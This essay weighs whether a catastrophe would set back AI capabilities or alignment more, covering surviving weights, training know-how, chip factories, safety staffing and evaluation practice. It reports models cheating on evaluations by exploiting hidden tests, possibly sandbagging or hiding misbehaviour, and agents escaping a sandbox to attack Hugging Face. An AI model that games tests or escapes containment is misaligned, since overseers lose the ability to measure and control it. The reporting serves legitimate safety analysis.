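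The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they fit disasters of different lengths. In a ten-year setback, people in a region that kept its power supply might never stop copying files. After a century without chip factories, MacAskill's forecast seems right for anything not on paper or film. The argument about know-how is strongest for setbacks of about ten years, so the survival of files is probably not its weakest point. Closed weights are the exception, because very few people are allowed to copy them.

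### What weights need in order to run

To use a file of weights, survivors would need suitable chips, driver software that lets a computer control them, a program that loads the weights and runs the model, and a steady supply of electricity. MacAskill doubts that these would last. Capacitors dry out, soldered joints crack, and some high-end systems will not run unless they can contact the manufacturer's server to check a licence.

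Hardware is already a barrier to running the largest models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* documentation, the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each fragment of text. But the selection changes from one fragment to the next, so the machine needs quick access to all the weights. Yotta Labs reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run the model as a service.

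A model answering one person's questions slowly could run on less hardware. A forum post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes running Kimi K3 on an older server with two ordinary processors, a lot of ordinary memory and a graphics card to help. After a catastrophe, old office servers might be easier to find than AI chips.

Small models run on a decent home computer, which is why SentinelLABS found so many of them on home connections. The lag of about four months applies only to the largest open models, so a survivor with only a home computer would be much further behind.

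### What a survivor could do with weights and a few servers

People with a surviving model's weights could run it straight away and ask it to explain a paper, write software or diagnose a fault. Whether it could help people relearn alignment is a harder question. They could also adapt the model by training it further on a modest set of examples, which takes far less computing than the original training. This often changes only a small add-on file and leaves the original weights as they are. Outsiders routinely adapt models this way, and Lambert and Brand use the number of adapted versions as one measure of a model's popularity.

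The surviving files would include safety material. Published evaluation tools and papers on training models to follow instructions are stored in the same archives as papers on making models more capable. An open-weight model also retains the effects of its safety training. This is an objection to the idea that a catastrophe would preserve capabilities and lose alignment, since anyone who copies capabilities material usually copies some safety material too.

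The safety training in the weights is less secure, however, because people who hold open weights can undo it. SentinelLABS counted at least 201 machines whose operators had set up models to answer without the usual guardrails. Survivors also could not tell from the weights why the developers had trained the model to refuse one request and accept another.

The survivor could not train a successor model, partly because information would be missing and partly because training takes too much computation. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. A server with eight chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second (roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100), would need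 about 23 years, and longer in practice because real training runs well below peak speed. For GPT-5, where Epoch's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ is more speculative, the same server would need about 260 years, and its chips would fail long before then.

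## What building a new frontier model still takes from people and factories

Ten thousand chips like those in that server, running at peak speed, could finish GPT-5's estimated training computation in about eleven weeks, so a region that kept one large data centre might have enough processing power to train a new model. Its engineers would still have to know how to run the job. If most of that knowledge is unwritten, the premise that capabilities knowledge is mostly written down is much weaker than it looks, and a catastrophe that killed engineers would set back capabilities as well as alignment.

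### What the published accounts leave out

Technical reports usually describe the recipe that worked. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a more candid account of how the company's engineers trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion weights. It begins by warning that published research omits the dead ends and the debugging, which makes every decision seem obvious in hindsight.

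Their own worst mistake was a bug in the software that divides a model among several chips, which left half the weights with improper starting values. The prediction error, which engineers normally watch for signs of trouble, looked fine. They noticed the bug only because the model scored lower than expected on tests and they had kept partly trained copies of its predecessor to compare it with. The new model was doing no better than the old one and would have cost almost twice as much to train, so they discarded the training done on the first trillion fragments of text and started again.

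Both that bug and the method that caught it are now documented, but the method depends on someone having a sense of what the score should be at that point in the run. A newcomer who saw the same numbers but had no earlier model to compare them with would have had no reason to stop.

Some other lessons are just as hard to guess. Adding scientific papers to the training text can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent material. Changes that help in small tests sometimes fail at full size. The engineers discovered by chatting with a half-finished model that their own code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) from its training examples. They also say nobody fully understands why the prediction error sometimes jumps, though it does so more often in larger runs. Survivors would have to begin with small runs, so they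 would meet the worst instabilities only when they scaled up.

Hardware failures also interrupt training. Meta published its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a large model it released in 2022. The engineers had to restart the training run by hand at least 35 times in about two months because machines failed.

Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline", in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than a team that trains one every year. A society with few chips would get little practice, so its engineers would presumably relearn slowly even if they had every published document.

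Within a company, the scarcest judgement may belong to very few people. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* explains that companies do only a few large pretraining runs a year, so every improvement has to fit into one of them. Companies can easily add people to gather data or write evaluations, but it seems impossible to add people to the group that makes the final decisions on data and model design. The argument about alignment relies on important knowledge being held by a few people, and this is an example of the same pattern in capabilities work.

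Companies also deliberately withhold a lot. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Competitors publish more about some models, but companies almost never release a full list of what failed.

### What companies pay for one researcher

In 2025 several companies paid or offered a fortune to hire one person, which suggests that files don't contain everything important. Ruoming Pang had led the development of Apple's foundation models before Meta recruited him with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). He left for OpenAI after seven months. Meta also offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with the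 highest bonuses and a strong share price, according to 金融界's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Tulloch refused, but he joined Meta some months later for an undisclosed sum and announced his departure in September 2026.

These figures are less certain than they look. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, reviews reports that Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also confirmed them and called the sums cheap compared with the value a company creates. But Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

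宁 argues that companies set these prices by how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. With tens of thousands of chips running, one wrong setting can waste millions of dollars in days, so someone who prevents a single failed run is worth a great deal. On this reading, companies pay the premium for whatever is currently the industry's bottleneck, and would pay it for something else if the bottleneck moved.

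That seems right, and it means the prices are good evidence that the know-how exists and that companies can't get it quickly from documents, but poor evidence of how long it would take to rediscover. A few months' lead may be worth a billion dollars to Meta in 2025 and almost nothing to a society spending decades on recovery.

The researchers who command these prices also change companies often. 宁 cites a count by People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Each move takes some know-how to another company, and a catastrophe is less likely to wipe out knowledge that is spread over several companies and countries. The same count gives Anthropic's researchers a median stay of 0.8 years, but Anthropic's research staff also grew by about 150%. If that growth happened in a year, at least 60% of them had joined within the year, so the short median is weak evidence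 that people leave quickly. The growth suggests that an experienced core can absorb more newcomers than it had members, at least while the core is still there to teach them.

### How quickly rivals catch up

A better measure of rediscovery time is how long a competitor takes to reproduce a result when it knows the result is possible but not how it was achieved. Reasoning models are an example. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (training on rewards), but it did not publish the method and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

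DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks after OpenAI's, and Google released one after about fourteen. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and described its method in a paper that included a short account of approaches that had failed. Hugging Face then started Open-R1, a public project to reproduce part of DeepSeek's process.

Collins's laser builders failed to copy a device from published articles, whereas the companies copying o1 had less written information and succeeded within months.

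The most likely explanation is that they already had most of what they needed. DeepSeek had been training large models for over a year, with its own software, data and staff. Some competitors may have been working on the same idea before September 2024. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have been a shortcut. The episode therefore shows that a particular secret gives little advantage over teams that are already generally competent, but not how long people without that competence would need to acquire it.

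General competence has become easier to acquire. BLOOM, a 175-billion-weight model that Hugging Face helped to make after GPT-3, took dozens of contributors a year of work on the software and data. Hugging Face now estimates that two or three people with enough compute could pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. They would start from a proven design and tested settings, much as Kimi K2's developers started from DeepSeek-V3. Such designs and settings let people copy the results of thousands of experiments.

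The estimate covers pretraining only, and it surely assumes two or three people who have done this before. Still, if three experienced survivors could restart the main stage of work, the field is in a fairly strong position. Many more than three people have the experience, and they live in several countries.

### Rebuilding results from the paper alone

Survivors without an experienced colleague would have to work from documents. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this, mainly on AI agents, which are programs that write and run code without step-by-step human direction. The OpenAI researchers chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. Each agent received a paper and had to write all the code for its experiments from scratch. It could browse the internet but not look at the original code or anyone else's reproduction. The researchers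 then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine, and an AI judge graded the work against a list of requirements written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 papers had 8,316 requirements in total, some for getting a result and others for correct code along the way.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, averaging 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from ending early. The other four models scored 6% or less. These figures date from early 2025 and are probably a very poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

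The human result should stay relevant longer. Eight people with, or studying for, doctorates in machine learning tried to reproduce four of the papers, with three attempts per paper. On three of those papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. The humans were slower at first, perhaps because they were reading, and overtook o1 after about a day.

Specialists who chose papers they felt confident about reproduced well under half of the listed requirements in roughly a working week. Survivors would have an easier task in some ways, because they could use the authors' code where a copy survived and would have longer than 48 hours. But the researchers also gave everybody a sheet of clarifications from the original authors, because the papers alone left things out. The sheet served the same purpose as the laser builders' repeated telephone calls, and nobody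 could write one after the authors had died.

Starace and colleagues found that even papers' original code was often incomplete or had bugs, and would not earn a perfect score on their test.

The chosen papers are also small enough to attempt on one graphics card, so even a perfect score would give little information about the instabilities of a run on thousands of chips. *PaperBenchX* (2026) extends the approach to other sciences, and its agents must produce a complete package that someone else can rerun from the start. A useful archive would need something close to this, and a typical paper provides much less.

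### How much the know-how is worth in compute

All this evidence shows that training know-how exists and that people can write down part of it, but not how much a developer loses by lacking it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure that with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and an estimate of its training compute. They then divided the differences in scores among compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer, and factors specific to the model.

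At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The compute used for the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Know-how mattered much more below the frontier. The best developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers, though DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. The compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among the large developers.

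The frontier result doesn't show that anyone with enough chips can build a frontier model, because the study includes only models that developers finished and released. A team that bought the chips but couldn't keep the training run stable would not appear in the data. The study probably also counts the skill of using very large amounts of compute as compute, since only skilled teams use that much. Its compute estimates are based on a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which leaves out the work of producing the text, so a small model trained on another model's answers can look remarkably efficient.

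The result below the frontier is more relevant to survivors, because they would have few chips and would be trying to reach levels that others had reached before. Know-how saves the most compute under those conditions. Published papers preserve at least some of the shared progress, but a developer's private advantage could disappear with its staff and servers. Survivors could therefore need many times more compute than the old companies would have needed for the same model.

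### Chip factories

Making the chips takes know-how that is harder to replace. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, but TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In each machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The hot tin gives off ultraviolet light of a very short wavelength, and mirrors made by the German company Zeiss focus it on the silicon.

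A working chip factory needs much more than finished machines. A chip goes through hundreds of processing steps over several months, and a slight fault in any of them can ruin it. Engineers spend years adjusting the steps until enough chips on each silicon wafer work. Much of the knowledge this takes is relational or somatic in Collins's sense, held by technicians who know how a particular machine behaves and when a reading is wrong.

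TSMC's plant in Arizona was close to a test of how well such knowledge can be transferred to a new site. The company announced the plant in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed this to 2025 because the area had too few workers with the specialised skills to install the equipment, and it brought technicians from Taiwan to help. It had also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training. Production began around the end of 2024, and according to early reports, the share of working chips was about the same as at comparable Taiwanese plants.

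TSMC did transfer its know-how to Arizona, but only with people travelling in both directions and a working factory to learn from. Even with money, patience and a parent company at full strength, it took more than four years. In Japan, TSMC opened a plant at Kumamoto less than two years after construction began. Japan already had a chip industry with experienced workers and suppliers, and that workforce probably explains part of the difference, though the comparison is loose because the Kumamoto plant makes older kinds of chip.

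China has been trying to build extreme ultraviolet machines without ASML's help, because the Dutch government has not allowed the company to sell them there. China has a great deal of money, many good engineers and a large chip industry that already uses ASML's older machines. A Chinese team that reportedly included former ASML employees had a prototype producing the right light by early 2025, but it had not made a working chip by the end of that year. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have made fairly advanced chips by using older machines in more steps, at higher cost.

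Advanced chipmaking depends on a few people in a few places at least as much as alignment research does, which weakens the argument that a catastrophe would set back alignment more than capabilities. A pandemic that killed most of the engineers in Taiwan and the Netherlands but left every building intact might stop production of advanced chips for many years. Those years would lengthen the setback to capabilities in the safety-margin formula.

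Chip factories matter only once the existing chips wear out or prove too few. Survivors with many working chips could get some way towards a new frontier model before they needed a factory, and until then the number of surviving chips matters more than the number of engineers.

### Which field needs more money

People who expect a catastrophe to set back capabilities more than alignment usually cite the money required as well as the chips. By 宁's count, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026. An impoverished society would not spend that much. If building dangerously capable AI requires anything like this spending, a severe collapse would prevent it for a long time.

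The resources required may shrink, though. Better methods produced the 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a fixed score, and any that survive would also reduce the compute needed for a second attempt. If the dangerous level of capability is not far above that of 2026 models, survivors would need to spend much less than the industry does now, because most of its spending goes on serving customers and competing to build still more capable models.

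Alignment research, as companies now practise it, is not cheap either. Anthropic reported that safety took 6% of the computing power it gave to AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the part used by AI systems doing research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic has not disclosed how much it spends on safety research, but Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* records that it spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, 6% would be around $540 million. The true figure must be a good deal lower, since much of the compute serves customers.

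The 6% figure supports the claim that capabilities need far more compute than safety, by roughly 16 to 1 at Anthropic. A disaster that destroyed 94% of the company's research compute would leave enough, on paper, for all of its safety work and nothing else. But safety researchers study models trained with the other 94%, and once nobody trains new ones, they can't find out how a more capable system would misbehave. Survivors would also have to choose to use scarce chips for safety when farms and hospitals would need them too.

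Alignment research varies in how much compute it needs. Conceptual and theoretical work, such as defining what it would mean for an AI to accept correction or proving what a training method can guarantee, needs people and time, and sometimes no equipment beyond paper. The 2022 forecast that alignment would continue through a collapse was about this kind of work. Some experiments also need little compute. One paper in the *PaperBench* set examines how training makes a language model less toxic, and the benchmark's participants had to try to replicate it on a single graphics card. Researchers can also study the inner workings of small open models on ordinary computers.

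Post-training a frontier model to behave well, and then testing whether it does, takes a large model and many chips. Testing an agent can mean running it for hours on each of hundreds of tasks, and comparing training methods means repeating the training. The results of this work apply most directly to the systems people are building, and no one has yet shown that theoretical research can replace it. A shortage of chips and money after a collapse would therefore hinder this work more than theoretical research, which could continue as long as some of the people who do it survived and had time to think.

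## Evaluation practice and research taste in small safety teams

The argument's second premise is that safety know-how is mostly tacit and that few people have it. The number of people is hard to check. Two estimates of Anthropic's safety staff, made six months apart, are 40 and 119.

### How many people work on AI safety, and where

One researcher who keeps a list of safety organisations estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so worked in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives a similar figure for researchers, though it may come from the same list.

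Only three organisations on the list work mainly on evaluation: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the non-profit METR, and Apollo Research. Together they had 100 people. Companies also have evaluation teams, but the list does not separate them from other safety staff.

| Employer | Main office | Technical safety staff, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | London | 50 |
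| Anthropic | San Francisco | 40 |
| METR | Berkeley | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | London | 30 |
| Goodfire | San Francisco | 29 |
| Apollo Research | London | 19 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | 15 |
| Redwood Research | Berkeley | 10 |

If everyone on the full list worked at their employer's main office, roughly 250 of the 600 would be in the San Francisco Bay Area and 120 in London. Some work in the same building. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR shares a Berkeley coworking space with other safety groups, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, is one floor above.

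The list has errors in both directions. It leaves out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10. The list also includes Apart Research twice. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), notes from a later attempt to map the field, describes the same difficulty. It reports that one man's name kept appearing in senior positions, at four organisations in all, and that nobody would count contractors like the author.

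Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, reports a newer count by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It included temporary fellows and people who look for bugs in return for rewards, which probably helps explain the 119 it found at Anthropic. Three of the companies called the estimates too low but would not give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and if so, any separate count of its safety staff is somewhat arbitrary.

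The ratio of about one in thirty exaggerates the difference between safety and capabilities research, since the 11,000 must include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. A good count of capabilities researchers is hard to find. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a June 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that existing measures often group together AI jobs that need very different skills.

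Safety and capabilities researchers are also spread differently around the world. Several developers of large models work in Beijing and Hangzhou, where few people have safety jobs. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found Chinese organisations less prominent in safety than in other areas of AI research. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes an underfunded PhD track and a handful of positions, and according to the 2026 notes, DeepSeek has almost no safety team. The 2025 list probably exaggerates the contrast, because readers pointed out that it omitted several Chinese groups. Still, a disaster that hit the United States and Britain much harder than China would kill a large share of the world's safety specialists and leave several teams able to train large models. A disaster centred on China would tend to spare most safety specialists and destroy several of those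 teams.

Money does not seem to limit the number of evaluators. In September 2026, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR had around 35 employees and could not hire enough researchers, although it had raised substantial funding and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Meta has paid many times that for people who build models. But if companies base such pay on what they would lose to a rival, the difference does not mean evaluators are easier to replace.

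### One evaluation, step by step

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to judge whether it could automate AI research. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model completes tasks of that length half the time.

Testers begin by choosing tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Much of this step is written down. METR (2024) wrote an example protocol for testing whether a model can act dangerously on its own, and published a standard format for tasks so that other testers could reuse them. METR described the whole package as a "beta" and an early working draft.

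The written material doesn't settle which tasks correspond to which danger. METR admits in its guide that the tasks measure something like general professional engineering and research ability, with only a loose link to particular threats. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that automatic scoring excludes open-ended work, and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of the testers' peers. The tasks also become too easy. METR needs some tasks that the model fails, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could only place the model's time horizon between 5 and 66 hours. Writing better tasks takes people who can guess which tasks the next model will fail.

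Next the testers build a sealed environment where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside. Usually this is a container, a software box with its own files and little or no internet access. The code that sets up the container records how it was built, so this step is probably the best documented, though a tester still has to think of every way the model could get out.

Elicitation takes more judgement. A model may fail because it refuses the task, misunderstands a tool or stops too early, and none of these failures shows that it lacks the skill. Testers therefore try it on practice tasks, work out what went wrong, improve the prompt or tools, and try again. METR's published guidelines help testers separate failures that a small fix would remove from failures that reflect a real lack of skill. They can't give an exact stopping point, because another week of work might always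 raise the score.

Testers also need the developer's help. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, a setup guide written for outside testers, and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. Survivors testing a model after a catastrophe might have the guide but nobody to answer questions about it, and they would have the railfree version only if someone had saved a copy.

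The testers read transcripts, the logs of what the model did. In some attempts, Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. To apply that definition, a tester has to understand the task well enough to notice when a model reached a correct answer by a forbidden strategy. The prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the testers may partly cause the behaviour they are counting.

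Finally, they decide whether to believe the score. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR also calculated results under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the tasks' reliable range |

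The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR considered none of them robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement seems sensible, but the testers could not have reached it just by following their protocol. Earlier models were easier to measure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

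A low score needs the same scrutiny, since it may reflect weak elicitation or a model holding back on purpose. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, so test recognition is already a practical problem.

The episode also supports the view that testers can write down much of this know-how. METR published all three numbers with the reasons for distrusting them, and anyone who reads the post will know to look for cheating. But the testers wrote the advice after the model surprised them, so a record that ends at a catastrophe would not cover the surprises of the next generation of models.

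### When a test escapes

Several companies had such surprises in 2026. During one security evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment and found an unauthorised way to communicate. They then attacked Hugging Face for several days, and hundreds of agents eventually joined in, Business Standard reports. Between July and September, developers disclosed other tests in which set-up mistakes had let models reach real systems.

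These companies had written procedures, and most of the people who wrote them were still there to ask. So the incidents are fairly strong evidence that the written practice had gaps. Some staff may also not have followed existing rules, which would be a failure of safety culture.

A mistake in a set-up file is easy to write down once somebody has found it, like the Iranian centrifuge workers' need for fabric gloves. But the agents were also better at escaping than their testers had expected. An archive from 2024 would describe containers that held the models of 2024. Survivors who trained a stronger model would have to notice for themselves that the archive's instructions were out of date.

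### What testers and developers have written down

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, in 2024. It has the code most evaluations need to load tasks, give a model tools, isolate it and score its answers, and a viewer for reading transcripts. Anthropic released Petri, which is also free, in 2025. A Petri user describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI model then plays the people and tools in it while talking to the model under test, and another grades the transcripts for signs of trouble such as deception.

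Anyone can copy both programs, and they reduce the skill testers need, as shared libraries do for people who train models. Petri also automates part of the transcript reading, but a human still has to check its grading. Survivors could use Petri only if they could run a fairly capable model as the grader.

Most leading developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each would require. METR has described what these policies have in common. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that reports its test results. Some researchers want them to write safety cases as well, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear industry has used safety cases for decades. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped write a template for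 arguing that a model is too weak to do serious harm in cyberattacks.

Evaluation reports are better at recording what people measured than why they trusted the result. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing AI roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. That evidence exists only in private files and in the memories of the people who saw it. If a catastrophe destroyed both, survivors would know METR's conclusion but could not check it.

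A second gap is in knowing how to train models to behave well. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, distinguishes people at AI companies who explore safety ideas from those who build them into products. The second group has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS Research says nobody can study this work outside the leading companies. Anthropic has published an 84-page "constitution", written mostly by one person according to Mint, that describes how its model Claude should behave. Survivors could read it, but they would still have to work out how to train a model to follow it.

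### Research taste

Research taste is judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and which results are worth trusting. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It concluded that taste was perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to develop. A researcher with taste can pick a promising direction, choose a project of sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

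People mostly learn research taste by working with someone who has it. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality drops, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. Juniors are plentiful. An April 2026 overview of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety fellowships that year, more than three times the estimated size of the technical field in 2025. If a pandemic killed people at random, most of the survivors with any training would be beginners.

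Taste is also hard to measure. Employers in the MATS Research interviews relied mainly on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a researcher they trusted. Some said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. MATS Research proposes that each fellow's mentor write a standard assessment. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, has suggested that a newcomer and a mentor both score the same list of research ideas and then discuss where they disagree.

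All these methods depend on an experienced researcher. A group of survivors without one would find it hard to tell which of them had good research taste, let alone teach it. They could still acquire it by trial and error, as the first people in the field did, provided they could tell from their results when they were wrong.

Capabilities research usually provides that feedback, because researchers can measure whether a change to the training method lowers the prediction error or improves the model's test scores. Hugging Face's engineers found the bug in SmolLM3 because a score was lower than they expected.

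In alignment, a better test score can be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR added that it could be more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. If a new training method halves the deception that testers detect, researchers have to judge whether the model has become more honest or just harder to catch, and they cannot settle this with another test of the same kind.

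Some safety work does have a clear score, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and capabilities work also takes judgement, since engineers who plan a large training run have to guess how the results of small tests will carry over. Sol's time horizon is a measure of capability, and interpreting it took a good deal of judgement. MATS Research didn't interview a comparison group of capabilities researchers, and it runs training programmes, so it has a stake in the idea that training matters.

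Alignment and capabilities research probably differ less in how much taste they need than in how soon researchers discover that their taste is bad. A poor choice in capabilities research wastes time and chips, but a disappointing score usually reveals it, whereas a poor choice in alignment might go unnoticed until a model does harm. Survivors could probably regain taste in capabilities research through practice, but in alignment they would depend more on someone who already had it.

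### What happened when safety teams broke up

If team know-how is as fragile as the argument assumes, dissolving a safety team should destroy some of it. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as people. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team.

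Nobody seems to have published a full account of where the members went, but several later moves are public. Leike joined Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team and is still working towards the same aim, according to Transformer. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment work, followed him to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which has an estimated 50 employees and $3 billion, according to the 2026 notes on the field. Its entire public output appears to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed shortly before the break-up, started an investment firm.

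Some work also continued at OpenAI. Bowen Baker, a former member of the team, was lead author of a 2025 study there on catching misbehaviour by monitoring a model's written reasoning. He and his colleagues warned that training a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. In June 2026 METR praised OpenAI for avoiding that kind of training and for closely monitoring how its staff used models internally. OpenAI evidently still had people who understood the problem two years after dissolving the team.

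So a good part of the members' individual know-how stayed in use. It is harder to establish what happened to the team's routines. Leike's group at Anthropic may have rebuilt some of them, but it was working with new colleagues and different models.

In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded a team that advised on preparing for very powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, later founded an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies. In 2023, Ought, a non-profit that did alignment research, transferred most of its staff and its intellectual property to Elicit, a new company that sells an AI research assistant. METR began as a group within the Alignment Research Center and continued its work after becoming independent in 2023. These cases suggest that members of a disbanded team can keep using what they know if their new employer wants the same work done, and that a team can stay together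 but stop using its safety skills.

The people who left these teams found new jobs quickly, often in the same city, at organisations with plenty of money and chips. After a catastrophe there might be no such organisation to join. The moves also concentrated some of the expertise at Anthropic. Leike and, for a time, Schulman went there, as did Sam Bowman, whose alignment group at New York University closed in 2024. A disaster in San Francisco could now kill people who would otherwise have worked on opposite sides of the country.

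## Safety culture and how organisations lose it

Safety researchers who change employers take their skills with them, but their warnings delay a release only if other people in the company act on them. Whether they do depends on whether managers want to hear bad news and engineers admit their own mistakes. Such habits and priorities make up an organisation's *safety culture*.

### The definition and how people measure it

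An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Other people used the term without agreeing on what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make it "an overriding priority" to give safety issues at a nuclear plant the attention they deserve.

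The advisory group divided safety culture into the framework that managers provide and the staff's response to it. Managers define who is responsible for what, hire enough people that nobody has to rush, and avoid rewarding output at the expense of safety. Staff ask what could go wrong before they start a task, and stop to think when something unexpected happens.

Written rules are part of the framework, but the group held that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. A rule can require operators to log every fault, but the log is useful only if they are not afraid to fill it in and somebody reads it. No one can keep up such a practice alone. Even scholars who doubt that groups know anything beyond what their members know would presumably accept that the practice stops when the group breaks up.

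Attitudes are hard to observe, and the group expected every organisation to claim that it already had the right ones, so it proposed looking for their effects. Inspectors can count unplanned shutdowns and overdue repairs, and ask staff whether people follow procedures when a quicker method is available. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that IAEA teams visit plants to review documents and procedures. The agency also offers a model that organisations can use to set goals and measure progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

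Safety engineers rank organisations by their safety culture. The scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) runs from "pathological", where people deny problems and blame each other, through "reactive", "bureaucratic" and "proactive" to "generative", the level of the most reliable organisations.

None of these measures is easy to interpret. A plant with few reported errors may be careful, or its staff may be afraid to report them.

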